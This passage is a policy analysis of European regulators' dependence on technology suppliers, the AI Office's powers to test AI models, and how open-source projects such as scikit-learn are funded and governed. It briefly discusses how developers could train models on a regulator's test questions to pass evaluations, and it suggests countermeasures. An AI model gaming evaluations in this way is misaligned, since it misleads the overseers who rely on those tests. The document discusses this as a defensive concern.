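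- If investigators keep drafts and evidence on the company's cloud, its staff or a foreign court might read them.
- An authority without experts of its own has to let the company explain how the product works.
- The company can decide which model the authority tests, for how long, and with what safeguards switched on.

An official who knows that a ban would shut down 20,000 inboxes may never propose one, even if the company has made no threats.

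### The Commission's own Microsoft 365

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection rules for those institutions. The Commission had not specified clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and it had not ensured enough protection for data that left Europe. The EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to fix these problems and to stop sending data to Microsoft and its contractors in countries whose data protection the EU had not recognised as adequate.

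The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In July 2025 the EDPS closed its enforcement case because the Commission had fixed the problems by defining the data and purposes, restricting transfers, and agreeing tighter terms with Microsoft on disclosing data to foreign authorities. The Commission continued to use Microsoft 365.

This case contradicts the strongest version of the conflict-of-interest argument, because a small authority ruled against the European Commission and obtained changes that other EU institutions could also use. The authority was less tied to Microsoft than the Commission was, and had begun testing Nextcloud for its own work in 2023.

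The Commission's conduct supports a weaker version of this claim. It went to court on the same side as its supplier, against its own supervisor. It may simply have thought the decision was wrong, but it would have had less reason to contest it if it could easily have changed its office software. As in Denmark, the outcome was a better contract with the same company.

The Commission also regulates Microsoft. In June 2024, three months after the EDPS decision, it formally accused the company of breaking competition law by bundling Teams, its program for meetings and messages, with its office software. In September 2025 it accepted Microsoft's promise to sell the software without Teams at a lower price, and imposed no fine. The Commission's dependence on Microsoft did not prevent an investigation. Outsiders cannot tell whether it made the Commission more willing to settle, because the Commission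 often settles such cases with companies it does not depend on.

### What the AI Office needs to test a model

The Commission's AI Office has to examine general-purpose AI models that developers normally keep on their own servers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and appoint outside experts. It can also evaluate a model through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no comparable right while it waited months for access to Mythos.

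The computing power for an ordinary test is affordable. If the AI Office gave a model 200 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each and two million tokens per attempt, the test would use 4 billion tokens and cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The test runs on the developer's chips, so the AI Office needs none of its own.

For a deeper test, an evaluator may want to train a model further to see which dangerous abilities its safeguards hide. Using 1,000 chips for a month at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $1.4 million. Europe's public supercomputers have enough chips for that, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights or let the evaluators work inside its own systems. For a leading proprietary model, getting this access is likely to be much harder than paying for the chips.

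Testing through the developer's interface also shows the questions to the developer, which could then train the next version to pass them, deliberately or by accident. The AI Office can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret until they are run, forbidding the developer to store them, and using ordinary paid accounts to check that customers get the same model as inspectors.

A legal right to access also has limits. If the US government again ordered a developer to shut out foreigners, the company would have to break either US or EU law. A European fine would punish the company for obeying its own government without restoring access to the model.

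The AI Office is also constrained by staffing. It had about 125 employees in 2025, only some of whom worked on model safety. That year it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside specialists to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Contractors can start quickly, but some testing firms also work for AI developers, so the AI Office needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' results.

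### Public teams that can check for themselves

Several European governments have built such teams, with very different amounts of money.

| Team | Staff | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PEReN, France, since 2020 | Roughly 20–30, mostly data scientists and engineers | Analyses platforms' data and algorithms for French ministries and regulators |
| INESIA, France, since 2025 | Experts from its member bodies | Coordinates research and testing on the safety and reliability of AI |
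| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, Seville, since 2023 | About 30 at launch | Helps the Commission inspect large platforms' recommendation systems |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom, since 2023 | More than 100 technical staff | Tests the most advanced models, often before release |

PEReN's main strength is that regulators can share it. France's competition authority, its media regulator and CNIL would each struggle to hire 25 engineers who can take apart a recommendation algorithm, and none of them would need all 25 every week. PEReN writes the code and analyses the data, but it cannot impose fines, and the authority that asked for help decides what to do with the result. With CNIL, for example, it built a demonstration of how a website could check visitors' ages without identifying them. At €200,000 per person a year, a team of 25 would cost €5 million, far less than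 the fines a single successful case can bring.

INESIA is a network rather than a new agency. France's economy ministry and its secretariat for defence and national security steer the network, whose members are PEReN, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. Using existing bodies saved time and money because their experts already had jobs and equipment. But each member also has other duties, which may compete with urgent model tests.

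The British institute comes closest to matching the developers' expertise. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and pays well above normal civil service salaries. But its early access to models has depended mainly on agreements with the developers, and the British government learned in June 2026 that the US government would not exempt it from an export order. Skilled staff make a government less reliant on a company's explanations, but they cannot guarantee access to the company's model.

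### Buying a tool or depending on it

Many officials reply that regulators have to use the leading tools to understand them. They are largely right. Someone who has never used an AI agent will have trouble judging whether a developer's warning about it is adequate, and regulators who work only with older models may worry about faults that developers fixed a year ago. AI can also help investigators find the relevant documents among a million.

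None of this requires the regulator to run its own office on the product. Consumer groups buy cars to crash-test them without becoming dependent on the manufacturer. A regulator becomes dependent on a supplier when it cannot do its work without that supplier, or when the supplier can learn what it is investigating. A regulator could ask whether it would still be able to open its case files the day after suspending a supplier's service.

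| Use by a regulator | Could it still work after suspending the supplier? | What might the supplier learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid accounts for testing models | Yes | The test questions |
| Translating published laws and reports | Yes, with another service | Very little |
| Searching confidential evidence | Only if another tool can read the same files | The evidence and the investigators' questions |
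| Email and case management | Not without a working replacement | Potentially the whole investigation |

For the first two uses, a regulator can choose any good commercial supplier, and it should buy from several so that its staff do not mistake one company's practices for the state of the art. It should keep email and case files on systems that are not run by any company it is investigating.

Searching evidence is the difficult case, because the best commercial model might find a document that a weaker one would miss. Switching to a competitor's model does not solve the problem, because if the AI Office used Gemini to search OpenAI's documents, it would put OpenAI's secrets on Google's servers. An open-weight model on the authority's own machines avoids this. To measure how much search quality they lose, investigators can hide 100 known documents in an old case file and count how many each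 model finds.

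## How shared public-good projects keep their independence

A tax authority that keeps its fraud model on its own servers still relies on software that other people maintain. The model might well use scikit-learn, a free library for finding patterns in tables of data. An analyst gives the library past tax returns, some known to be fraudulent, and it fits a model that scores new returns. Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed* (2025) puts scikit-learn's downloads at 2.5 billion.

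Unlike PyTorch and TensorFlow, scikit-learn grew up in a European public institute and has never belonged to a platform company. It is therefore a good test of whether a digital commons (software, data or models that a community shares and governs together) can take money from companies and governments without coming under their control. Three questions help to judge a project's independence:

- Who can stop it, by withdrawing money, staff or machines?
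- Who can redirect it towards their own goals?
- Who can close it off, so that new versions are no longer free for everyone?

### From a student project to €32 million

David Cournapeau started the library in 2007 as a student, with money from Google's Summer of Code programme. It was inactive until four researchers relaunched it with support from Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and published the first version in February 2010. Over the next 13 years Inria spent an estimated €1.5 million on it, counting salaries, grants, offices, computing and events. That is about €115,000 a year, a little over half the €200,000 assumed for one engineer on the PyTorch fork. Volunteers did much of the work, and universities in New York and Sydney paid some of the maintainers.

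In 2018 Inria's foundation set up a consortium through which companies could sponsor the project for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year and, in return, advise on the roadmap. Members have included Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, the insurer AXA and the fashion house Chanel.

In November 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant in its national AI strategy, about 21 times what Inria had spent on scikit-learn in total. The grant covered more than scikit-learn. In May 2022 the government tasked Inria with developing open software for every stage of working with data and models, according to Le Monde's *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d’Alexandrie » du code source* (2025). This became a five-year programme called P16. It launched publicly on 12 September 2024, almost three years after the grant was announced, according to *Launch of P16 "Sovereign digital commons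 for data science"* (2024), a notice from SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre.

### What maintainers and funders told a researcher

In *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development*, Osborne (2024) followed the project through much of this wait. He interviewed 25 maintainers, sponsors and officials between November 2021 and April 2023, visited their offices and read internal documents. Only three sponsoring companies and two government officials took part, so the study is much stronger on the maintainers' views than on the funders'. The project's community manager reviewed the findings, which helps with accuracy but may have softened some criticism.

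The maintainers welcomed the state's money mainly because it would let them plan several years ahead. But officials first asked them to expand into deep learning, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and build a "sovereign" alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow. The maintainers refused because this was outside their expertise, and the officials dropped the request. That was fortunate for both, since €32 million would have paid for less than a year of a full PyTorch fork at the cost estimated earlier.

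The government also wanted new data science tools that did not compete with French companies. This demand was harder to resolve, because any useful free tool is likely to compete with somebody's product. None of the money had arrived 17 months after the announcement, and one official explained that the finance ministry wanted a measurable return on something that has no market price. Scikit-learn had other income in the meantime, but a project that had hired people in expectation of the money could have gone bankrupt.

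Companies understood maintenance better because they used scikit-learn every day, and they told the maintainers about problems that academics rarely see. Some wanted favours in return. One sponsor asked for changes to the documentation that two maintainers considered free advertising, and a dispute once ended a company's membership. Nvidia's interests fitted the project's more easily. It paid a maintainer to help the library run on different kinds of hardware, including Nvidia's chips.

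Many of the largest users paid nothing. Google employees made up 3.7% of the people who had proposed changes to the code, and Inria employees 0.9%, but Google had not joined the consortium. François Goupil, the community manager, said that such contributions are useful but make more work for the maintainers, who have to review them. He would rather the companies paid for a maintainer.

Goupil also liked the government's condition that the project find matching money elsewhere in Europe. He thought it would be dangerous to depend entirely on either companies or the French state. Osborne reaches the same conclusion. It is plausible, but he studied only one project, which had always had several funders.

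Scikit-learn's published voting rules also help protect its independence. An ordinary change to the code needs the approval of two core contributors and no objection from any other core contributor. Larger decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. If a proposal doesn't reach two-thirds within a month, a Technical Committee decides, by simple majority if necessary.

Osborne presents the limits on this committee as a way to restrain sponsors, but two committees seem to have shared the name. The consortium's committee gave sponsors a voice, while the one described in the voting rules consists of seven maintainers. Sponsors have no vote in the project. Their employees can earn a vote, as any contributor can, and keep it if they change jobs.

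The developers adopted these rules in February 2019, a few months after the consortium began. Of the 49 people entitled to vote, 26 voted in favour and the others did not vote (Mueller, 2019, *New Governance document accepted!*).

### The spin-off

The French government wanted a plan, backed by private investors, for supporting the work after the grant ended. Gaël Varoquaux, one of scikit-learn's founders, admits that this was not his strength. He and his colleagues turned to Yann Lechelle, a former chief executive of the cloud company Scaleway. In late 2023 Inria spun off a company called Probabl, and in February 2024 the whole scikit-learn team at Inria moved there.

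Probabl says its mission is to "develop, maintain at the state of art, and sustain" open-source tools for data science. It is a *société à mission*, a form of company that French law introduced in 2019. These companies write a social purpose into their articles, appoint a committee to monitor whether they pursue it, and pay an independent body to verify this. If a company fails the check, a court can order it to stop using the title. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* reports that Probabl's bylaws also contain its commitment to open source.

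Varoquaux explains that the company's shareholders and board are each divided into three voting groups, or colleges: outside investors, founders and staff, and public institutions. The French state and Inria are both shareholders. Varoquaux remains a civil servant at Inria, spends 10% of his time advising the company without pay from it, and holds one of the smallest stakes among the founders.

In October 2025 Probabl raised €13 million, which brought its total to €18.5 million. The French venture capital firm Serena and the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, which uses scikit-learn, led the round. Mozilla Ventures and a French state fund also took part. Lechelle told Sifted that private investors had been hard to convince because they thought sharing a company with the government would be too complicated politically.

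Probabl plans to earn money from support, sponsorship, training and a commercial product called Skore, which helps teams of data scientists work together. Varoquaux rules out two common business models for scikit-learn: open core, in which a company gives away the basic version and sells closed additions, and dual licensing, in which a company offers the same code free on strict terms or for a fee on looser ones. Probabl would sell things that open-source developers seldom want to build, such as access controls and legal compliance for large firms.

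In practice, this is hard to distinguish from open core. A bank's login system clearly belongs in a paid product. But a tool that warns an analyst about a badly tested model could be useful to every student, and Probabl has to decide whether to offer it to scikit-learn or keep it for Skore.

### Five channels of control

Probabl has more influence over scikit-learn than anyone else, but other organisations also provide things that the project needs.

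| Channel | Who provides or holds it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' salaries | Mainly Probabl; Nvidia pays one full-time maintainer; NASA and two large charities pay for some work | Slow the project or change its priorities |
| Trademark | Inria owns it; Probabl has the exclusive licence | Stop a fork from using the name |
| Donated computing | GitHub and CircleCI run tests; Anaconda stores trial versions | Delay new versions until the project finds a replacement |
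| Hosting platform | GitHub, which Microsoft owns | Lock developers out of the place where they work |
| Board seats | Investors, staff and public institutions at Probabl | Redirect the company, though not the project's votes |

Salaries matter most because a maintainer who loses one keeps the right to approve changes but has less time to review them. scikit-learn's *Institutional support* lists eleven people at Probabl, including Varoquaux. Microsoft paid another long-standing maintainer from 2020 to 2026. The project did not collapse when this funding ended, because no other funder left at the same time.

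The same list includes the US space agency NASA, which helps to pay for a library that the French government regards as essential to its digital sovereignty. Donations go through NumFOCUS, a non-profit in Texas. A US order against NASA or NumFOCUS could therefore affect the project, although Probabl's staff in Europe could continue working on it.

The trademark mainly limits forks. Probabl's *scikit-learn® brand guidelines* (2025) let anyone say truthfully that their project builds on scikit-learn's code, provided they add that it has no official association with scikit-learn. They may not use the name in the project's title. A cloud company may say that its service features scikit-learn but cannot sell it as "scikit-learn Cloud". These rules protect users from imitations, but maintainers who left Probabl after a quarrel would have to start again under an unknown name.

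Leaving GitHub would be a nuisance. Every developer has a copy of the code, but the bug reports and years of discussion are on GitHub, and the project uses membership of its GitHub group to record who can vote. Regular backups of the reports, discussions and membership list would cost very little.

Probabl's staff cannot win a project vote on their own, but they might be able to block a proposal. If 26 people voted, as in 2019, a proposal would need 18 votes, so nine opponents could stop it. Probabl may have about nine voters, depending on how many of its eleven contributors can vote. A blocked proposal would then go to the Technical Committee, where three of the seven listed members work for or advise the company.

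### Would the structure survive impatient investors?

Probabl has about ten people working on open source and about ten on its commercial product, Skore, according to its *Teams and employees*. At €200,000 each, they would cost €4 million a year, so without any sales the €13 million would last a little over three years, until early 2029, or less if Probabl hires more people. If Skore sells badly, investors will want either a new plan or a buyer.

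Closing the licence would be the most visible response and probably the least profitable. Anyone could continue developing the last open version, as Redis's competitors did. Lechelle has also promised not to change the licence, and the company would have trouble explaining a reversal to customers who chose it to avoid lock-in.

Probabl is more likely to respond less visibly, for example by moving five of its ten open-source engineers to Skore. This would not breach the licence or, on a generous reading, its mission. Users would wait longer for bug fixes. The mission committee could object, but the worst legal penalty would be losing the title of mission-driven company.

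The three colleges help only if the public institutions can veto important decisions. If each college had one vote, investors and founders could outvote the public institutions, and both would profit from selling the company. Varoquaux calls the arrangement a balance of power but does not give the voting weights. With enough votes, shareholders can also rewrite the articles that contain the mission.

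Inria's strongest protection is therefore the trademark. If its contract allows it to withdraw the licence after a sale, or when Probabl neglects the library, a buyer would risk paying for a company that could no longer use the name. Inria should publish those conditions. It would also need maintainers, since all those it employed have left for Probabl. Rehiring ten would cost about €2 million a year, which P16 or a similar programme could set aside in advance.

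This structure would probably keep scikit-learn free to use. It offers much less assurance that Probabl will go on paying people to improve it.

### Volunteers, a public agency and a consortium of states

Three other European projects avoid outside investors altogether.

| | BLOOM | Sovereign Tech Agency | Digital Commons consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Trained one large open model | Pays for maintenance of open-source software | Lets governments run shared digital projects |
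| Started | 2021 | October 2022, as the Sovereign Tech Fund | October 2025 |
| Money | Computing time worth about €3 million, plus the participants' time | €11.5 million from the German government in its first year | Contributions from member states and the EU |
| Who decides | Working groups, with Hugging Face as organiser | The agency chooses projects; their maintainers agree the work | Mainly member states |
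| Result | A model with 176 billion parameters, published in July 2022 | Contracts with about 60 projects in its first years | A trial of joint funding for maintenance |

BLOOM came from BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteers from about 60 countries. Hugging Face brought them together in 2021, and French public research bodies contributed time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. Separate groups chose the training text, designed the model and studied its social effects. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia helped adapt the training software.

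BLOOM's final training run used 384 Nvidia chips for about 117 days in 2022. That is 1.08 million chip-hours, worth about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The model could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it. Its licence banned certain harmful uses, so it was not open source in the strict sense.

No single organisation could easily have turned BLOOM to its own purposes, because so many people worked on it in public. But nobody was obliged to continue the work either. The participants went back to their jobs, smaller models overtook BLOOM within about a year, and BigScience never trained a successor. The fixed allowance of computing time also left little room to change course. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, and in March 2022, the month training began, Google's DeepMind published evidence that about 20 would work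 better.

BLOOM's approach therefore suits a demonstration or a research project. A hospital that wants a model supported for ten years needs an organisation that pays people to maintain it.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency looks for software components that many programs depend on and too few people maintain, then signs contracts for specific work, such as fixing weaknesses or improving tests. It does not buy shares or take over the project's name. The economy ministry provided the first money, and the agency belongs to SPRIND, a federal innovation agency.

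It has supported components such as OpenBLAS, a library of mathematical routines. Scikit-learn relies on such routines, and a maintainer told Osborne that only two people looked after OpenBLAS. Few ministers have heard of the library and no company would build a brand on it, but a great deal of European research software would fail if OpenBLAS failed.

The agency also funds foreign organizations. In 2023 it agreed to give €1 million to the US-registered foundation behind GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers. This makes sense because German users benefit from a software fix wherever the programmer lives.

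The agency can stop paying a project but can seldom end it, because most projects have other contributors. It also can't restrict access to the code. It might still redirect a small project by offering money for one kind of work and not another. The agency's main weakness is that a German government could cut its budget in any year. Its results are also hard to prove, because nobody sees the failures that successful maintenance prevents.

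France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded the Digital Commons consortium to work on shared public-good projects. It is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created for projects involving several member states. It can own assets, sign contracts and receive national and EU money, so one government could leave without ending the work. Member states must hold the majority of votes in its assembly.

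Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) compares such consortia to international treaties, because they are slow to set up and better suited to governments than to scattered groups of developers. It reports that the Digital Commons consortium is already testing maintenance funding with the Sovereign Tech Agency. This seems a good division of labour, since the agency knows how to pay maintainers and the consortium can collect money from several countries. But it is too early to judge the results, and the Commission's strategy gives the consortium several jobs without specifying a budget for it.

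### The EU Open Source Strategy

That strategy, which the European Commission published with its proposed cloud law in June 2026, is the EU's largest plan so far for supporting open source. Besides the planned maintenance fund and European copies of critical code, several measures concern AI:

- The Commission wants to support open-source models, new model designs and software for AI agents. It gives priority to open-source software for running the AI Factories and gigafactories.
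- A new European Digital Public Infrastructure Foundation would look after open-source projects that the EU has paid for. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) add that it would have a separate branch for AI.
- With ENISA's help, the Commission would list the open-source components on which Europe depends most and which are most exposed.
- Calls for proposals on industrial AI would favour open source, and competitors in the same industry would get help to develop basic software together.

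The foundation would give projects an owner with staff. BLOOM had no permanent home, and software from EU research projects often has no such owner after the project ends. The foundation could employ maintainers and hold trademarks, so a company could sell services based on a library without controlling its name. But if the Commission and governments controlled its board, they could redirect every project in it at once. The maintainers should therefore choose some board members and keep the final say on technical decisions.

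The European Commission estimates that all the measures will need €2 billion in public and private money over seven years, but it does not say how much should come from each. The current seven-year EU budget provides €800 million for open source. If companies paid half of the €2 billion, the public share would be €1 billion, only a quarter more than the current €800 million, and part of that would come from national governments.

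The Commission concedes that current funding focuses too little on keeping projects going. Its Next Generation Internet programme, for example, has divided about €190 million among more than 1,700 small projects since 2018, or roughly €110,000 each. That pays one engineer for about six months. A study by the consultancy Gartner found that 74% of the projects continued after their first grant. This is encouraging, though those projects may range from thriving companies to software with one person answering messages at weekends.

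### Three criticisms of the strategy

Open Future objects that the Commission narrowed the plan from open digital ecosystems to open-source software. Wikipedia, the free map OpenStreetMap and shared scientific datasets receive little support, although developers train AI on them. The group warns that without lawful, well-kept European data, open European models may be capable but still depend on data that others control. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a free software library is of limited use to a laboratory that cannot get enough text in Maltese, for example.

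It also warns that buying from European open-source companies could replace one set of corporate dependencies with another. As a remedy, it proposes that those who profit most from shared software help pay for it. The strategy does not require them to. If public money took over the cost of maintaining all the shared software that Google and Amazon use, it would subsidise those companies.

The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for users' rights over software, welcomes the strategy but says it falls short on concrete goals, milestones and secure funding. This criticism is mostly right. The strategy's annexes list 14 indicators, such as the share of critical components that receive support, but set no target for any of them. One of the few numerical goals, 30 million users of open-source office, messaging and email tools by 2030, has little to do with AI.

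FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* is less reliable on spending figures. It describes €264 billion as Europe's "public IT spending" and suggests redirecting half of it, but that estimate excludes government spending, so ministers could not redirect the money.

April, a French association that promotes free software, wants a binding rule that public bodies use free software unless they can justify an exception. In *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), it criticises the Commission for only encouraging this instead of requiring it. A strict rule would give open-source firms steady customers, but a hospital with a better proprietary scanner program would need an easy way to claim the exception.

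April also rejects the geographical idea of sovereignty behind much of the plan, which divides suppliers into EU and non-EU. It prefers to ask how much control users have and whom they can trust. This is the better test for shared software. One of the Commission's indicators counts new foundations based in the EU, and it would rise even if none of them fixed any software faults. The indicator on critical components would show whether the money reaches software that people use.

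### When a government is the funder

Critics of public funding argue that it only replaces corporate influence with political influence. The history of scikit-learn partly supports them. French officials tried to turn the library into a rival to PyTorch, restricted what its developers could build and delayed its funding. Two sponsors told Osborne that such a large grant could politicise the project.

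Governments elsewhere have attached stricter conditions to their grants. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the US non-profit behind the programming language that scikit-learn's users work in, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant. The terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes, even with money from other sources, and would have let the government demand the grant back. The foundation could afford to withdraw because it had other income.

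Political priorities also change. In 2024, a draft of the EU's research programme for the following year included no money for Next Generation Internet, and many open-source groups protested. A project that relied only on that funding would have had to stop, even though nobody had tried to influence its work.

These cases are a reason to limit how much any one funder pays, not to leave the work to sponsors, because a company can do the same damage. If a government pays three of a project's ten engineers and withdraws, the other seven can carry on, but if it pays eight, the maintainers can hardly refuse its requests.

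Governments can reduce the pressure further by paying several years in advance and by funding work that the maintainers have agreed to. They should also pay for ordinary upkeep, because a grant that covers only new features adds code without paying anyone to repair it.

A "European" label might also drive away contributors. Of the people who had proposed changes to scikit-learn's code by March 2023, 34.0% were in the United States and 8.9% in India, so losing both groups would remove more than two-fifths of the total. The three EU countries among the ten most active, Germany (8.5%), France (6.9%) and the Netherlands (2.2%), accounted for 17.6%. These figures count people rather than the value of their work, and paid maintainers in France did far more than most contributors.

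No one has shown that the French grant drove contributors away from scikit-learn, and many programmers may not care who pays for it. They would have more reason to care if the project gave French companies features first, required maintainers to be European citizens, or rejected useful support for foreign chips. Scikit-learn has done none of these things, and its rules give everyone who earns a vote an equal one, wherever they live.

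Shared projects need contributors from around the world, which conflicts with some of the proposed rules for sovereign clouds. At the strictest assurance level, a ban on foreign control over software might count against a library whose most active maintainers live outside the EU. The negotiators could avoid this by checking whether a European team can inspect, build and repair the library on its own, wherever its contributors live. The team in Paris can do this for scikit-learn, as long as somebody keeps paying them.
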